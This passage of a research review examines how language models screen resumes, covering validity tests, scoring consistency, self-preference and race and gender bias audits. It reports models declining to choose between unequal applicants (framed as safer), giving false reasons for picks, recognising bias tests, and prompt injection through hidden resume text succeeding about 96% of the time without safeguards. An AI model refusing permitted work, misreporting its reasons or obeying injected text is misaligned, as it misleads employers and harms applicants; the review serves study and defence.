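Keeping both would take little storage. At ColPali's 257.5 KB per page, 10,000 two-page resumes would take up about 5 GB. Processing them would also be fairly quick. IBM's *Granite Embedding Vision R2* (2026) describes a model that processes about 35 pages per second on one high-end chip, so the same resumes would take under ten minutes. The model can also search text indexes built with IBM's matching text model, so an employer with such an index could keep it and add images only for scans.

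*VLD-RAG* (2026) uses an image index to search by layout and meaning, and a text index to find exact matches for numbers, IDs and rare names. For resumes, the text index would match terms such as "CPP" and employers such as Quantim Foods, while the image index might find applicants whose resume text was scrambled during extraction.

Merging the results of image and text search has brought only small gains so far. When Loison and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro the top five pages from each kind of search, it answered 54.7% of the hard questions correctly, compared with 54.5% with image search alone and 52.1% with text search alone. In the Duke study, adding written descriptions of the figures to the text raised the overall score from 0.74 to 0.75.

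Text makes a bigger difference after the search, when a model reads the pages it found. In *Found but Not Read* (2026), adding OCR text to the page images raised answer accuracy by 13 to 16 points, and an exact text layer roughly doubled that gain. The benefit disappeared for charts and figures, which matter little on resumes. An employer that searches by image should therefore still pass the text layer to any model that reads the shortlisted resumes.

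If software first removes everyone without "SQL" in the skills field, image search can't bring back an applicant whose skill the parser missed. Running both searches on all applicants avoids this, and a recruiter can then check the original resumes of people who rank high in the image search but fail the text filter.

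## Controlled tests of whether language models pick the better applicant

Once software has read a resume, an employer can ask a language model whether the applicant deserves an interview. How useful the answer is depends on its validity, the extent to which screening decisions favor applicants who are better qualified or do better in the job.

Validity is hard to measure because employers only see the work of people they hire. If a model wrongly rejects Zoë Brandt, nobody learns how well she would have run the payroll, so the employer's records don't show the mistake. Researchers have often compared models with recruiters' ratings or past hiring decisions instead. But recruiters make mistakes and have biases too, and a model that copied all of them would get a perfect score.

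Vendors have published little evidence of their own. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) cites a review in which only one of 18 companies selling hiring assessments had published validation studies for its models.

### Pairs in which one applicant is better by construction

Castleman and colleagues at Princeton worked around the missing job records by creating resumes so that they knew in advance which applicant was better. They collected 186 job descriptions for 25 job titles, mostly in technology companies, and had a language model list each job's required and preferred qualifications. A model then wrote a base resume that met every requirement and nothing more. It created weaker applicants by removing one to three required qualifications, and stronger ones by adding up to three preferred qualifications.

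Applicant A counts as better than applicant B if A has every relevant qualification that B has, plus at least one more, so nobody has to decide how much each qualification should count. Suppose a payroll job requires SQL and lists a CPP certificate as preferred, and Brandt has both. A copy of Brandt's resume without the certificate is weaker than the original, and a copy that also lacks SQL is weaker still.

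Nine models compared the resumes two at a time, in random order, and could pick either applicant or decline to choose. The test had 2,361 unequal pairs and 4,448 equal ones, in which the resumes differed in wording and in signals of race or gender. Castleman and colleagues used two measures:

criterion validity = unequal pairs in which the model picked the better applicant / all unequal pairs

discriminant validity = equal pairs in which the model declined to choose / all equal pairs

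In the table below, the first two columns of results are averages across the resumes written by Gemini 2.5 Pro and those written by Claude Sonnet 4. The last two columns cover only software engineering jobs.

| Model | Picked the better applicant, one qualification apart | Picked the better applicant, three apart | Picked the weaker applicant | Declined to choose between equals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
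| Claude Sonnet 4 | 90% | 99% | 0% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 87% | 99% | 2% | 98% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85% | 98% | 0% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 79% | 97% | 2% | 75% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 78% | 98% | 0% | 37% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 70% | 93% | 1% | 90% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66% | 77% | 14% | 18% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 55% | 92% | 0% | 72% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 47% | 82% | 2% | 96% |

Llama 3.3 70B picked the better applicant less than half the time when the applicants were one qualification apart, mostly because it declined to choose. When it did pick someone for the software jobs, it was right about 97% of the time. For the median model, 93% of failures on unequal pairs were refusals to choose. Castleman and colleagues argue that refusing is safer than picking the weaker applicant. An employer could pass those cases to a recruiter, but a system that has to rank everyone can't refuse to choose.

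Llama 3.1 8B had the opposite problem. It picked a winner in 82% of the equal pairs and chose the weaker applicant in about one in seven of the unequal pairs. Some models gave false reasons for choosing between equal applicants, such as "better formatting" when the formatting was much the same.

Some of the answers counted as errors look defensible. In one pair, the stronger resume had an added sentence about "technical curiosity and passion", and six of the nine models declined to choose. Many recruiters would also decline, since anyone can write that sentence. In another pair, the only difference was a computer science degree, and seven of eight models declined. But the job description asked for a degree "or equivalent practical experience", so the applicant without one may have been just as qualified.

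Other features of the test probably made it easier than real screening. When Castleman and colleagues made the same kinds of edits to real resumes that software engineers had posted on Reddit, average criterion validity fell by 9 points, and it fell by 6 points on synthetic resumes for nurse practitioners. Real applicants also rarely have all of another applicant's qualifications and more. One might have eight years' experience and no certificate, while another has the certificate and three years' experience. The method can't test a choice between them because neither is the correct answer by design.

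A qualification can also be missing because of a reading error. If a parser drops "SQL" from Brandt's resume, a model like Claude Sonnet 4 will usually prefer an identical applicant whose resume was parsed correctly. A model that judges its input well will therefore quite reliably carry the parser's mistakes into its decisions.

### Scores and verdicts from models of 2026

All nine of those models are now out of date. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) applied the same method to four newer open-weight models: MiniMax-M3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Nemotron-3-Ultra and GPT-OSS-120B. They used 14 jobs in India, from backend engineering to orthopaedic surgery, with 15 versions of a resume for each job. Fifteen experts in these fields checked the intended order of the resumes. Their average agreement was 81%, so even a ranking built into the resumes is open to some dispute.

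Roy and colleagues asked for the judgment in several forms, including a yes/no shortlisting decision and a score from 0 to 100. All four models responded to changes in qualifications more reliably when they gave a score. For the backend engineering job, MiniMax-M3 gave the base resume an average of 72. Removing three required qualifications lowered the average to 59.5, and adding three preferred ones raised it to 81.2. But when asked for a yes/no decision, the model shortlisted all three versions every time.

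The scores don't mean the same thing from one model to the next. Roy and colleagues looked for the cutoff that best reproduced each model's own yes/no decisions:

| | MiniMax-M3 | Nemotron-3-Ultra | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best cutoff | 53 | 56 | 73 | 73 |
| Balanced accuracy at that cutoff | 91.8% | 98.7% | 78.4% | 79.9% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of the model's acceptances and the share of its rejections that the cutoff reproduces. A score of 65 would usually mean "shortlist" from Nemotron-3-Ultra and "reject" from GPT-OSS-120B. An employer that changed models but kept its old cutoff could unintentionally change who gets an interview. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-OSS-120B, even the best cutoff often contradicted the model's own decisions.

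A third form was a checklist, on which the model marked each qualification as present, absent or unclear. A recruiter should be able to verify a checklist more easily than a single score. All four models reliably spotted added qualifications, but the rate at which they noticed missing required ones ranged from 26% for MiniMax-M3 to 87% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A checklist from the weaker models could credit applicants with skills that aren't on their resumes.

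These results show that a recently released model can still screen applicants poorly. They don't cover the strongest commercial models of late 2026, which may well do better.

### Relevant experience and misleading keywords

A much easier test is whether a model can tell that an applicant is in the wrong profession. Webster (2025), in *Fairness Is Not Enough*, ran this test on the free versions of eight AI platforms. For five of them, he tested both the standard "fast" version and a "slow" one that reasons for longer, for 13 systems in all.

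Webster wrote three resumes, for a senior finance manager, a retail HR manager and a call-centre team manager at a bank. Each resume was meant for a different job, and each system scored every resume from 1 to 100 for all three jobs. For a job as HR manager, ChatGPT's fast version gave the HR resume 83, the call-centre resume 61 and the finance resume 24. Grok's fast version gave them 92, 92 and 89.

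In a second test, the job was director of finance at PepsiCo and the applicant had worked as a waiter and barista. One version of the resume was plain. The other was full of finance jargon in absurd contexts, such as overhearing customers discuss working capital. These are the results for six of the systems:

| System | Average lead of matched over mismatched resumes | Waiter's plain resume | Waiter's resume with jargon |
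|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, fast | 41 points | 10 | 10 |
| Gemini, fast | 54 | 10 | 10 |
| Claude, fast | 51 | 10 | 30 |
| Copilot, fast | 35 | 25 | 45 |
| Le Chat, slow | 37 | 10 | 89.5 |
| Grok, fast | 5 | 15 | 92 |

Grok's explanation was that conversations with finance professionals had given the waiter "a practical understanding of corporate finance". ChatGPT's response described the same resume as a "clever and humorous attempt" at imitating financial language. Eleven of the 13 systems gave the jargon-filled resume a score of 45 or less, so most weren't simply counting keywords, as some older screening software does.

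Webster's ranking of the systems is less convincing than these raw scores. It uses omega squared, an estimate of the share of the variation in scores that comes from whether the resume matched the job. That share falls if the mismatched resumes get widely different scores, even when they deserve them. Claude's fast version separated matches from mismatches by more points than ChatGPT's did, yet it came ninth and ChatGPT came first.

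The experiment also favored ChatGPT, because Webster had used ChatGPT-4o to confirm how well qualified the three applicants were for their own jobs. It gave them 92, 83 and 66. In the experiment, ChatGPT's fast version gave averages of 91.8, 83.3 and 65.8. This was presumably the same model or a close relative, so the agreement isn't evidence that the applicants deserved those scores. The waiter test doesn't have this weakness, since a waiter isn't qualified to be a finance director regardless of ChatGPT's score.

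Three resumes and one prompt are too few to rank products, and the companies have since replaced these versions. Passing the test also proves little, because recruiters seldom need help telling a waiter from a finance director. The two clear failures, by Grok and Le Chat, are more informative because both models gave fluent reasons for their scores. A recruiter who read only those reasons might not have noticed anything wrong.

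### Whether the same resume gets the same score twice

Language models can give different answers to the same question. Webster submitted each resume to each system six times without a name and calculated the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation as a percentage of the mean. Most results were under 6%, but the highest was 29.5%, for Gemini's slow version on the call-centre manager who had applied to be a senior vice president.

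Webster overstates the problem by concluding that an applicant with an average score of 75 could plausibly get anything from 53 to 97. That range assumes scores vary by 29.5%, which is a standard deviation of 9.8 points divided by a mean of 33.3, and the percentage is high partly because the mean is low. On the HR resume, which the same system gave an average of 77, the standard deviation was 4.5 points. The call-centre manager would have missed almost any cutoff on all six attempts.

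Smaller variations matter more when a score is near the cutoff. Gemini's fast version gave the HR resume an average of 84 with a standard deviation of 8.3. If the scores followed a normal distribution, a cutoff of 80 would reject this applicant about three times in ten. An employer could reduce the problem by averaging several scores, but that would cost more.

Repeatable scores alone don't show that a model judges resumes well. Grok's fast version gave all three resumes a score of 92 every time, so its coefficient of variation was zero.

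Switching versions changed scores more than repeating the question did. ChatGPT's slow version gave the HR resume 68 points, 15 fewer than the fast version, and Gemini's slow version gave the call-centre manager 29 fewer than its fast version. Different models also disagree about the final decision. In *AutoScreen-FW* (2026), three language models, including GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, were split on 39% of resumes.

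The wording of the employer's instructions can also matter. When Castleman and colleagues rephrased the instructions by hand, Gemma 3 12B's criterion validity on software jobs fell from 96% to 69% because the model far more often declined to choose. The validity of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 changed by no more than two points.

### The same qualifications, presented differently

Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, kept the instructions fixed and varied the presentation of the resumes. They invented 102 applicants for 17 occupations, some clearly better qualified than others, and wrote five versions of each resume: a plain bulleted list, one with padding, one in paragraphs, one polished as an AI tool would do it, and one with simulated text extraction errors. They used software to check that each version kept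 the same facts.

Small open models scored every resume separately, and Chen and Xiao compared the scores within each occupation. Llama-3.1-8B did best, giving the better applicant the higher score in 78% of pairs, but changing the format of both resumes changed the outcome in 30% of comparisons. Mistral-7B gave the better applicant the higher score in 64% of pairs, and the format change altered 41% of its comparisons.

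Chen and Xiao broke the changes down by cause for another model, Qwen2.5-7B. Simulated extraction damage changed 47% of comparisons, AI polish 40%, paragraphs 38% and padding 25%. If larger models behave similarly, a reading-order error could affect who gets an interview even when the extracted text includes every word of the resume. That would be a reason to spend money on good text extraction even if a capable model judges the applicants.

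The percentages overstate how often the two applicants switched order. Chen and Xiao count a change whenever the result moves between "A is ahead", "B is ahead" and "tied", so a move from 80–80 to 81–80 counts as much as a reversal. In a fifth of the pairs, the applicants were of the same level, so their order hardly matters. The models are also far smaller and older than those most employers would now choose.

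### Whether models prefer resumes that they wrote

Many applicants now use a language model to polish their resumes, so the employer's model may be judging its own writing. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, tested the effect using 2,245 resumes that people had written before such tools were common.

Xu and colleagues changed only the summary at the top of each resume. They gave a model the resume without its summary and had it write a new one of 30 to 80 words. They then showed the same model the original and new summaries side by side, without the rest of the resume or any job description, and asked it to pick the stronger candidate. They repeated this with nine models.

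They measure self-preference as a difference between two probabilities:

self-preference = P(chosen, if the judge wrote it) − P(chosen, if someone else wrote it)

The model must choose one of the two summaries. Its self-preference is the percentage of the time it picks its own summary minus the percentage of the time it picks the human's. A model that picks its own 91% of the time and the human's 9% of the time has a self-preference of 82 percentage points, and zero means no preference. Eight of the nine models preferred their own summaries, by 26 to 98 points.

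#### Were the rewritten summaries simply better?

A model might choose its own summary because it is clearer. To allow for this, Xu and colleagues used a regression that controls for length, word choice, tone, grammar and how closely each summary matches the rest of the resume. It estimates β, the effect of the model's own authorship on the log odds of being chosen, and they convert it back to a difference in probabilities:

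self-preference = (e^β − 1) / (e^β + 1)

For GPT-4o, β was 2.305, which gives 0.82, or 82 points. The six larger or commercial models had values of 67 to 82 points, the range that Xu and colleagues report in their abstract. The value was 28 points for Mistral-7B, and 12 and about zero for the two smallest models.

They also hired 18 people to compare summaries without knowing who had written them. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA-3.3-70B consistently chose their own versions even where these readers preferred the human-written ones. That is better evidence than the regression, because it doesn't depend on a list of measurable features. But each comparison had only three readers, who judged 30 pairs each.

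The new summaries also often contained more information, which is a bigger problem. One applicant's own summary mentioned a "friendly and outgoing attitude" and skill with network problems. GPT-4o's version added a degree from Ohio State University, fluency in Twi and experience as a teacher, nursing aide and receptionist, all taken from elsewhere in the resume. A judge that sees only the summaries has good reason to prefer GPT-4o's version, and the controls for style can't fully remove this advantage.

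Xu and colleagues ran a second version of the experiment that comes closer to a fair comparison. The models revised the human's summary under instructions to keep every claim and add none. These are the quality-adjusted results, in percentage points, calculated from the published regressions:

| Judge | New summary written from the resume | Human's summary revised |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82 | 49 |
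| LLaMA-3.3-70B | 79 | 69 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 78 | 47 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72 | 64 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 68 | 54 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 67 | 63 |
| Mistral-7B | 28 | 26 |

The preference shrank for every model in the table but remained large. GPT-4o's 49-point preference means it would still choose its own revision about three times in four.

Most of this advantage seems to come from using any good model, rather than the one the employer uses, so "self-preference" may be the wrong name for much of it. When models compared their own summaries with another model's, the effect was small and sometimes reversed. After adjusting for quality, DeepSeek-V3 preferred its own summaries to GPT-4o's by 12 points, but GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek-V3's to its own by about 18. LLaMA-3.3-70B had no clear preference.

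#### The effect on a shortlist

To estimate the effect on hiring, Xu and colleagues simulated shortlists in 24 occupations. Each pool had two summaries for each of five applicants, one written by a person and one by the judging model, and the model chose four of the ten. They report that applicants who used the judging model were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist, depending on the occupation. The gap was largest in fields such as sales and accounting and smallest in fields such as agriculture.

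It isn't clear what those percentages measure. Taken literally, "60% more likely" means about 2.5 of the four places went to AI-written summaries and 1.5 to human ones. But elsewhere Xu and colleagues use the same phrase for a difference in selection rates. On that reading, the split would be 3.5 to 0.5.

The simulation used the fully rewritten summaries, with their extra facts, and again left out the rest of the resume. A real screening model would see the degree and languages elsewhere in the resume with either summary, so the advantage is probably smaller in practice. Nobody appears to have measured it on complete resumes with current models. The simulation also didn't include summaries by other models, so it can't show that applicants need to guess which model the employer uses.

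#### Two remedies

Xu and colleagues tried two ways to reduce the preference. In one, they told the judge to ignore whether a person or an AI had written the text. In the other, they took a majority vote among the judge and two very small models with little or no self-preference.

| | GPT-4o | LLaMA-3.3-70B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 82 points | 79 | 72 |
| With the instruction | 61 (26% lower) | 30 (62% lower) | 60 (17% lower) |
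| With the vote | 30 (63% lower) | 23 (71% lower) | 29 (60% lower) |

The paper describes these results inconsistently. Its introduction gives a reduction of 17% to 63%, although the highest figure is 71%. Its conclusion states that both methods cut the preference by more than half, but the instruction did so for only one of the three models.

The vote is less impressive than it looks, because two extra judges flipping coins would also cut the main model's self-preference exactly in half. They would overrule the main model only when both disagreed with it, which would happen a quarter of the time. If the main model chose its own summary with probability p, that summary would win the vote with probability 1/4 + p/2. The small models reduced self-preference somewhat more than coin flips would, but judging by the regression, their choices were close to random. Random votes would also weaken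 the main model's ability to spot the better applicant, and Xu and colleagues don't report whether the panel could still do so.

Another option is to judge applicants on extracted facts such as jobs, dates and certificates, and leave out the summary. That would remove the text in which style matters most, but make the decision depend more on the parser.

### Text that only the software sees

Some applicants put text in their resumes that screening software reads but a human reader won't notice. *ResumeShield* (2026) cites a study of about 200,000 real resumes from a screening vendor, which found such text in around 1% of them and found that it had become more common over the previous one to two years.

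*Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) examined two collections of resumes. In 90.5% and 95.7% of the resumes with hidden text, that text added content such as skills or experience rather than giving the model orders. Invented skills can also fool a keyword filter, so going back to older software wouldn't solve the problem.

In *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of adding self-promotional text that contained no new qualifications. The text reliably raised an applicant's rank when few others used it and the applicants were about equally good. The benefit shrank quickly as more applicants used it and collapsed once the practice was widespread. When applicants differed in quality, the text helped less on average, but it occasionally lifted a weaker applicant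 above a stronger one.

Direct instructions can be far more effective against an unprotected system. In Roy and colleagues' experiments, about 96% of the requests embedded in resumes succeeded without safeguards. Telling the model who had authority to change the rules and clearly separating the resume from the model's instructions reduced this to below 6%, but an employer that relied on these safeguards alone would still let some requests through.

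Traditional OCR could provide a further check. It reads the image of the page, so it should miss most text that a person can't see, while software that copies the PDF's text layer will include it. A large difference between the two versions would be a reason for someone to open the file, though a corrupt PDF or poor OCR could also cause one.

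## Paired-resume tests of race and gender bias

A language model that reliably picks the better applicant can still treat two equally qualified applicants differently because of their names. Researchers check for this with paired-resume tests, which submit resumes that are identical except for a signal of race or gender, such as the name. If a screener advances Zoë Brandt's resume under the name Emily Walsh and rejects it under the name Lakisha Washington, her qualifications can't be the reason. The results for a single pair could differ by chance, so researchers use thousands of pairs and report the callback gap, which is the difference in percentage points between the rates at which two groups are advanced.

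### The gap among human employers

The best-known test, *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), predates AI screening. Bertrand and Mullainathan answered newspaper job ads in Boston and Chicago with fictitious resumes, randomly giving each one a white-sounding or African-American-sounding name. Resumes with white names got 50% more callbacks. Applicants with white names had to send about 10 resumes to get one callback, and those with African-American names about 15, according to NBER's summary, *Employers' Replies to Racial Names*. Those figures imply callback rates of about 10% and 6.7%, a gap of roughly 3 percentage points. A stronger resume also helped applicants with white names more than those with African-American names.

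*Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (Kline, Rose and Walters, 2022) reports a much larger test, with over 83,000 applications for entry-level jobs at 108 of the largest US companies. The companies contacted 24% of the applicants within 30 days. Distinctively Black names lowered the chance of contact by 2.1 percentage points.

The most discriminatory fifth of companies accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. Men and women heard back equally often on average, but some companies favoured men and others women. The gaps varied little between the outside firms that ran the companies' hiring websites, so Kline and colleagues think screening software is unlikely to explain why some companies discriminated more than others.

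### Embedding search and the 85% figure

In *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*, Wilson and Caliskan (2025) describe an early test of AI screening, a simulation they had published the year before. Three embedding models compared 554 resumes, each under many different first names, with 571 job descriptions in nine occupations. The 10% of resumes most similar to each description counted as selected. The models favoured white-associated names in 85.1% of tests, Black-associated names in 8.6% and neither in 6.3%.

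These are shares of statistical tests, so 85.1% doesn't mean that white applicants got 85% of the places or were 85% more likely to be chosen. Wilson and Caliskan ran one test for each combination of model and occupation, and each test asked whether the selected resumes were split more unevenly than chance would explain. They used the chi-square statistic:

χ² = sum of (observed − expected)² / expected

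Suppose a test covers 10,000 selected resumes, which is about what 63 job descriptions with 160 selections each would give. If 5,100 have white names and 4,900 have Black names, then:

χ² = 100² / 5,000 + 100² / 5,000 = 4

A statistic above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level, so this test would count as favouring white names even though the selection rates, 10.2% and 9.8%, would differ by only 0.4 points. The real gaps may have been much larger, but the 85.1% figure doesn't measure their size.

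The race percentages also don't quite fit the 27 tests that Wilson and Caliskan describe, since 8.6% of 27 is 2.3, not a whole number of tests. The percentages presumably come from a larger set of tests.

Name frequency may also explain part of the racial difference. Wilson and Caliskan chose white names that were about 5.5 times as common in a large body of text as the Black names, to reflect the US population. An embedding model may handle rare names differently, whatever group they suggest.

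### Fourteen language models on one test

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) adapted Kline and colleagues' experiment to language models. They took 6,006 real postings for entry-level US jobs and invented four pairs of applicants for each, 24,024 pairs in all. Both applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. The models received one applicant at a time, as structured data rather than a formatted resume, and output "yes" or "no" on whether to offer a phone screen.

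If a model gives both applicants in a pair the same answer, that pair adds nothing to the gap. Only split decisions count. GPT-3.5, the oldest model in the test, advanced only the white-named applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black-named applicant in 443:

callback gap = (953 − 443) / 24,024 = 510 / 24,024 ≈ 2.12 points

McNemar's test checks whether such a difference could easily be chance. Without any preference, the 1,396 split decisions should divide about evenly, with 698 on each side. The test statistic is:

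χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c) = (510 − 1)² / 1,396 ≈ 185.6

Here b and c are the two counts of split decisions. The cutoff is again 3.84, so chance is not a plausible explanation for GPT-3.5's gap. GPT-5.4-mini's counts were 871 and 904, which give a statistic of only 0.6.

In the table below, a positive gap favours white names or men, and a negative gap favours Black names or women. An asterisk marks results significant at the 5% level. The gender test used 48,048 pairs per model. Gao and colleagues date Claude Haiku 4.5 to October 2024, but the table uses October 2025, when Anthropic released it.

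| Model | Released | Callback rate | Race gap (points) | Gender gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 91% | +2.12* | +1.92* |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 25% | −0.35 | −5.80* |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 48% | −0.61* | −1.85* |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | 42% | −3.01* | −0.84* |
| Llama-3.3-70B | November 2024 | 52% | −0.16 | −0.53* |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | June 2025 | 40% | −0.37* | −0.03 |
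| GPT-oss-120b | August 2025 | 13% | −0.16 | −0.68* |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | August 2025 | 44% | −1.04* | −2.12* |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | 46% | −0.70* | −0.41* |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | November 2025 | 58% | −0.40* | not tested |
| Qwen3.5-397B | February 2026 | 49% | −1.04* | −0.63* |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | 78% | −0.14 | +0.11 |
| Gemma-4-31B | March 2026 | 53% | −0.67* | −0.18* |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 65% | −1.60* | −0.67* |

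None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white names or men. Nine favoured Black names, although the results for Gemini and Grok are not significant after correction for the number of models tested. Ten of the 12 later models in the gender test favoured women.

GPT-3.5 rejected about 8% of the white-named applicants and 10% of the Black-named ones. Gao and colleagues describe this race gap as larger than the human one, which they give as 1.6 points, but Kline and colleagues' headline figure for the human gap is 2.1 points, practically the same as GPT-3.5's. The gaps are also hard to compare because GPT-3.5 advanced 91% of applicants, while the human employers contacted 24%.

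The evidence for a reversal between generations is weaker than it looks in the table, because only one model dates from 2023. Gao and colleagues suggest that companies overcorrected for bias when training later models, but they didn't test this. They also argue that race and gender gaps are correlated across models, but without GPT-3.5, the correlation in their published figures is close to zero (about −0.07). Claude 3 Haiku, for example, has by far the largest gender gap but no significant race gap.

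Names may still affect individual applicants when the callback gap is small. GPT-oss-120b gave split decisions in 2,803 pairs, about 12% of the total, but these favoured each group almost equally. It advanced only about 3,100 white-named applicants, and in 1,382 of those cases it rejected the identical applicant with a Black name. Some of these reversals may be random, since a model can give different answers to the same prompt. Gao and colleagues didn't repeat identical prompts to measure how many were.

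### Choosing between two applicants

The gaps are much larger when a model has to choose between a man and a woman. *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions* (Rozado, 2026) gave 22 models a job description and two resumes for the same profession, one under a man's name and one under a woman's, then repeated the test with the names swapped. Across 70 professions and about 30,700 decisions, the models chose the woman 56.9% of the time. All 22 favoured women, and adding a line that stated each applicant's gender raised the share to 58.9%.

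The order of the resumes mattered even more. The models chose whichever applicant came first 63.5% of the time, and 21 of the 22 had a significant preference for the first. Since women came first in half of the comparisons, the two averages are enough to work out how the effects combine. If a is the share of women chosen when listed first and b is the share chosen when listed second, then:

(a + b) / 2 = 0.569

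(a + 1 − b) / 2 = 0.635

This gives a ≈ 0.70 and b ≈ 0.43, so a woman listed second lost more often than she won, despite the overall preference for women. An employer that fed applications to such a model in order of arrival would favour people who applied early.

When Rozado had the models score each resume separately from 1 to 10, the preference for women almost vanished. Women scored 0.09 standard deviations higher on average, and no single model had a significant gap. The paired resumes were closely matched, so a tiny preference was probably enough to settle a forced choice. Real applicants usually differ more, so their names should matter less. But the last few people on a shortlist may be as closely matched as Rozado's pairs.

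An employer can reduce the order effect by running each comparison twice, with the applicants in both orders, and treating a changed answer as a tie, though this doubles the cost. Letting the model answer with a tie also helps. In Castleman and colleagues' experiment, the better models nearly always gave a tie for equally qualified applicants.

### The newest models

*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested newer and mostly larger models, three commercial (Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra) and two open-weight (Qwen3.5-397B and Kimi K3). It put 40 names on each of 12 resumes and asked the models for a rating from 1 to 5, a yes/no decision, or a ranking of four applicants with ties allowed. It did the same for loan applications and medical triage.

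None of the 36 planned comparisons of race and gender groups showed a significant difference after correction for the number of tests. In hiring, the rate of "yes" decisions differed by 0.2 percentage points between Black and white names, on a base of 56%, which is within the margin of error. Resumes with Black names received slightly higher ratings, by about 0.05 on the five-point scale, but this difference was not significant after the correction.

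A test can also find no difference because it isn't sensitive enough. To check, Vohra and Ravikiran planted differences of known size in the triage rankings. They measured a planted difference of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.25 as 0.19, but couldn't reliably detect one of 0.10. With extra hiring data, they could rule out an average penalty for Black names of more than about 0.05 places in a ranking of four. The result is solid for those 12 resumes, but they are a small sample.

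Being listed first raised a resume's rank by 0.11 places. That is more than any measured difference between groups, although the margin of error is too wide to be sure the effect was really larger. It looks much weaker than in Rozado's experiment, but these models are newer and could also declare a tie, so it isn't clear which change explains the difference.

Vohra and Ravikiran also asked the models what the requests were for. When four applications were identical except for names suggesting different races, the models described the task as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time and ranked all four equally every time. They did the same when the only difference was a hobby or a neighbourhood, so these ties are little evidence that the models are unbiased or that they are hiding their preferences. When the applications also differed in quality, only 2% of the answers mentioned a bias test,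 and for single resumes none did. The race comparisons in rankings use the sets that differed in quality.

*Minimal But Conditional* (2026), an audit of three models from July, tried to provoke bias by using weaker applicants, a more casual prompt and language about "culture fit". Race and gender effects stayed very small, though one open-weight model reacted to a few explicit signals of minority status. The audit also confirmed that the models responded to real differences in applicant quality, so the effects weren't small because the models ignored the resumes.

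### Why the studies disagree

A model's age can't explain all the conflicting results, because the same model or model family can lean in opposite directions in different studies:

- GPT-3.5 favoured white names and men in Gao and colleagues' yes/no test. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, by Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, it rated women and minority applicants higher.
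- GPT-4o-mini favoured women for phone screens by 1.85 points, but in *Before a Human Reads the Name* it estimated higher salaries for the male versions of resumes.
- Claude 3.5 Sonnet preferred women in Rozado's comparisons. Wen, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *FAIRE*, found that it ranked men first nearly 90% of the time.

Gaebler and colleagues used 801 real applications for teaching jobs in Texas, each with a resume and the transcript of a video interview. They made eight versions of each application by changing names, pronouns and other signals of race and gender, then had eight models rate them from 1 to 5. The models generally gave women and minority applicants moderately higher ratings. In GPT-3.5, the pattern held when the researchers reworded the prompt, left out the interviews or replaced the racially diverse school district with a mostly white one. Something about teaching or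 the rating task may therefore explain why Gao and colleagues got a different result using profiles with little detail for entry-level corporate jobs.

Unequal resumes can also create a false gap. Wen and colleagues had the models rank men and women whose resumes came from different people, so some of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's preference could reflect differences between the resumes. One of Vohra and Ravikiran's side tests seemed to show a penalty of 0.32 rating points for Black names, but it had accidentally paired those names with weaker applications. The difference fell to 0.01 points once they compared the same applications.

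Test results depend partly on what the model is asked to do. A yes/no decision hides small differences unless the applicant is near the model's threshold, while a forced choice between applicants reveals them. A score can do either, depending on how the employer uses it. If only applicants with the top score are shortlisted, a difference too small to matter on average can decide who is chosen. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), a study of 18 models, found that scoring and shortlisting departed further from equal treatment than direct comparison did.

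*Before a Human Reads the Name* describes an experiment in which five models, most of them older, estimated salaries for 2,484 resumes, each in male and female versions for six racial or ethnic groups. Every model gave the male versions higher estimates, by 1.0% to 2.8% on average. A model might therefore prefer a woman for the interview and still suggest paying her less.

Gao and colleagues varied only the name. The salary experiment also varied titles, pronouns and descriptions, so a man might be called a "technical lead" and a woman a "people manager". To separate these effects, its researchers combined each type of name with each type of description on 300 of the resumes. Male-coded descriptions raised the salary estimate in every case, by 1.0% to 2.9%. Male names, titles and pronouns on their own raised it by 1.2% to 1.5% in three of four models when the prompt described an ordinary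 recruiter, but in only one of four when the prompt described a senior expert. GPT-4o-mini's pay gap seems to come from the descriptions alone.

The signal of an applicant's background can also be too weak for a model to detect. When the researchers asked four of the models to identify the applicants' backgrounds, the models recognised nearly all the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions but only 8% of the white ones. For most of the other white versions, they answered that they couldn't tell. A comparison of "Black" and "white" versions may therefore compare resumes that clearly signal race with resumes that don't.

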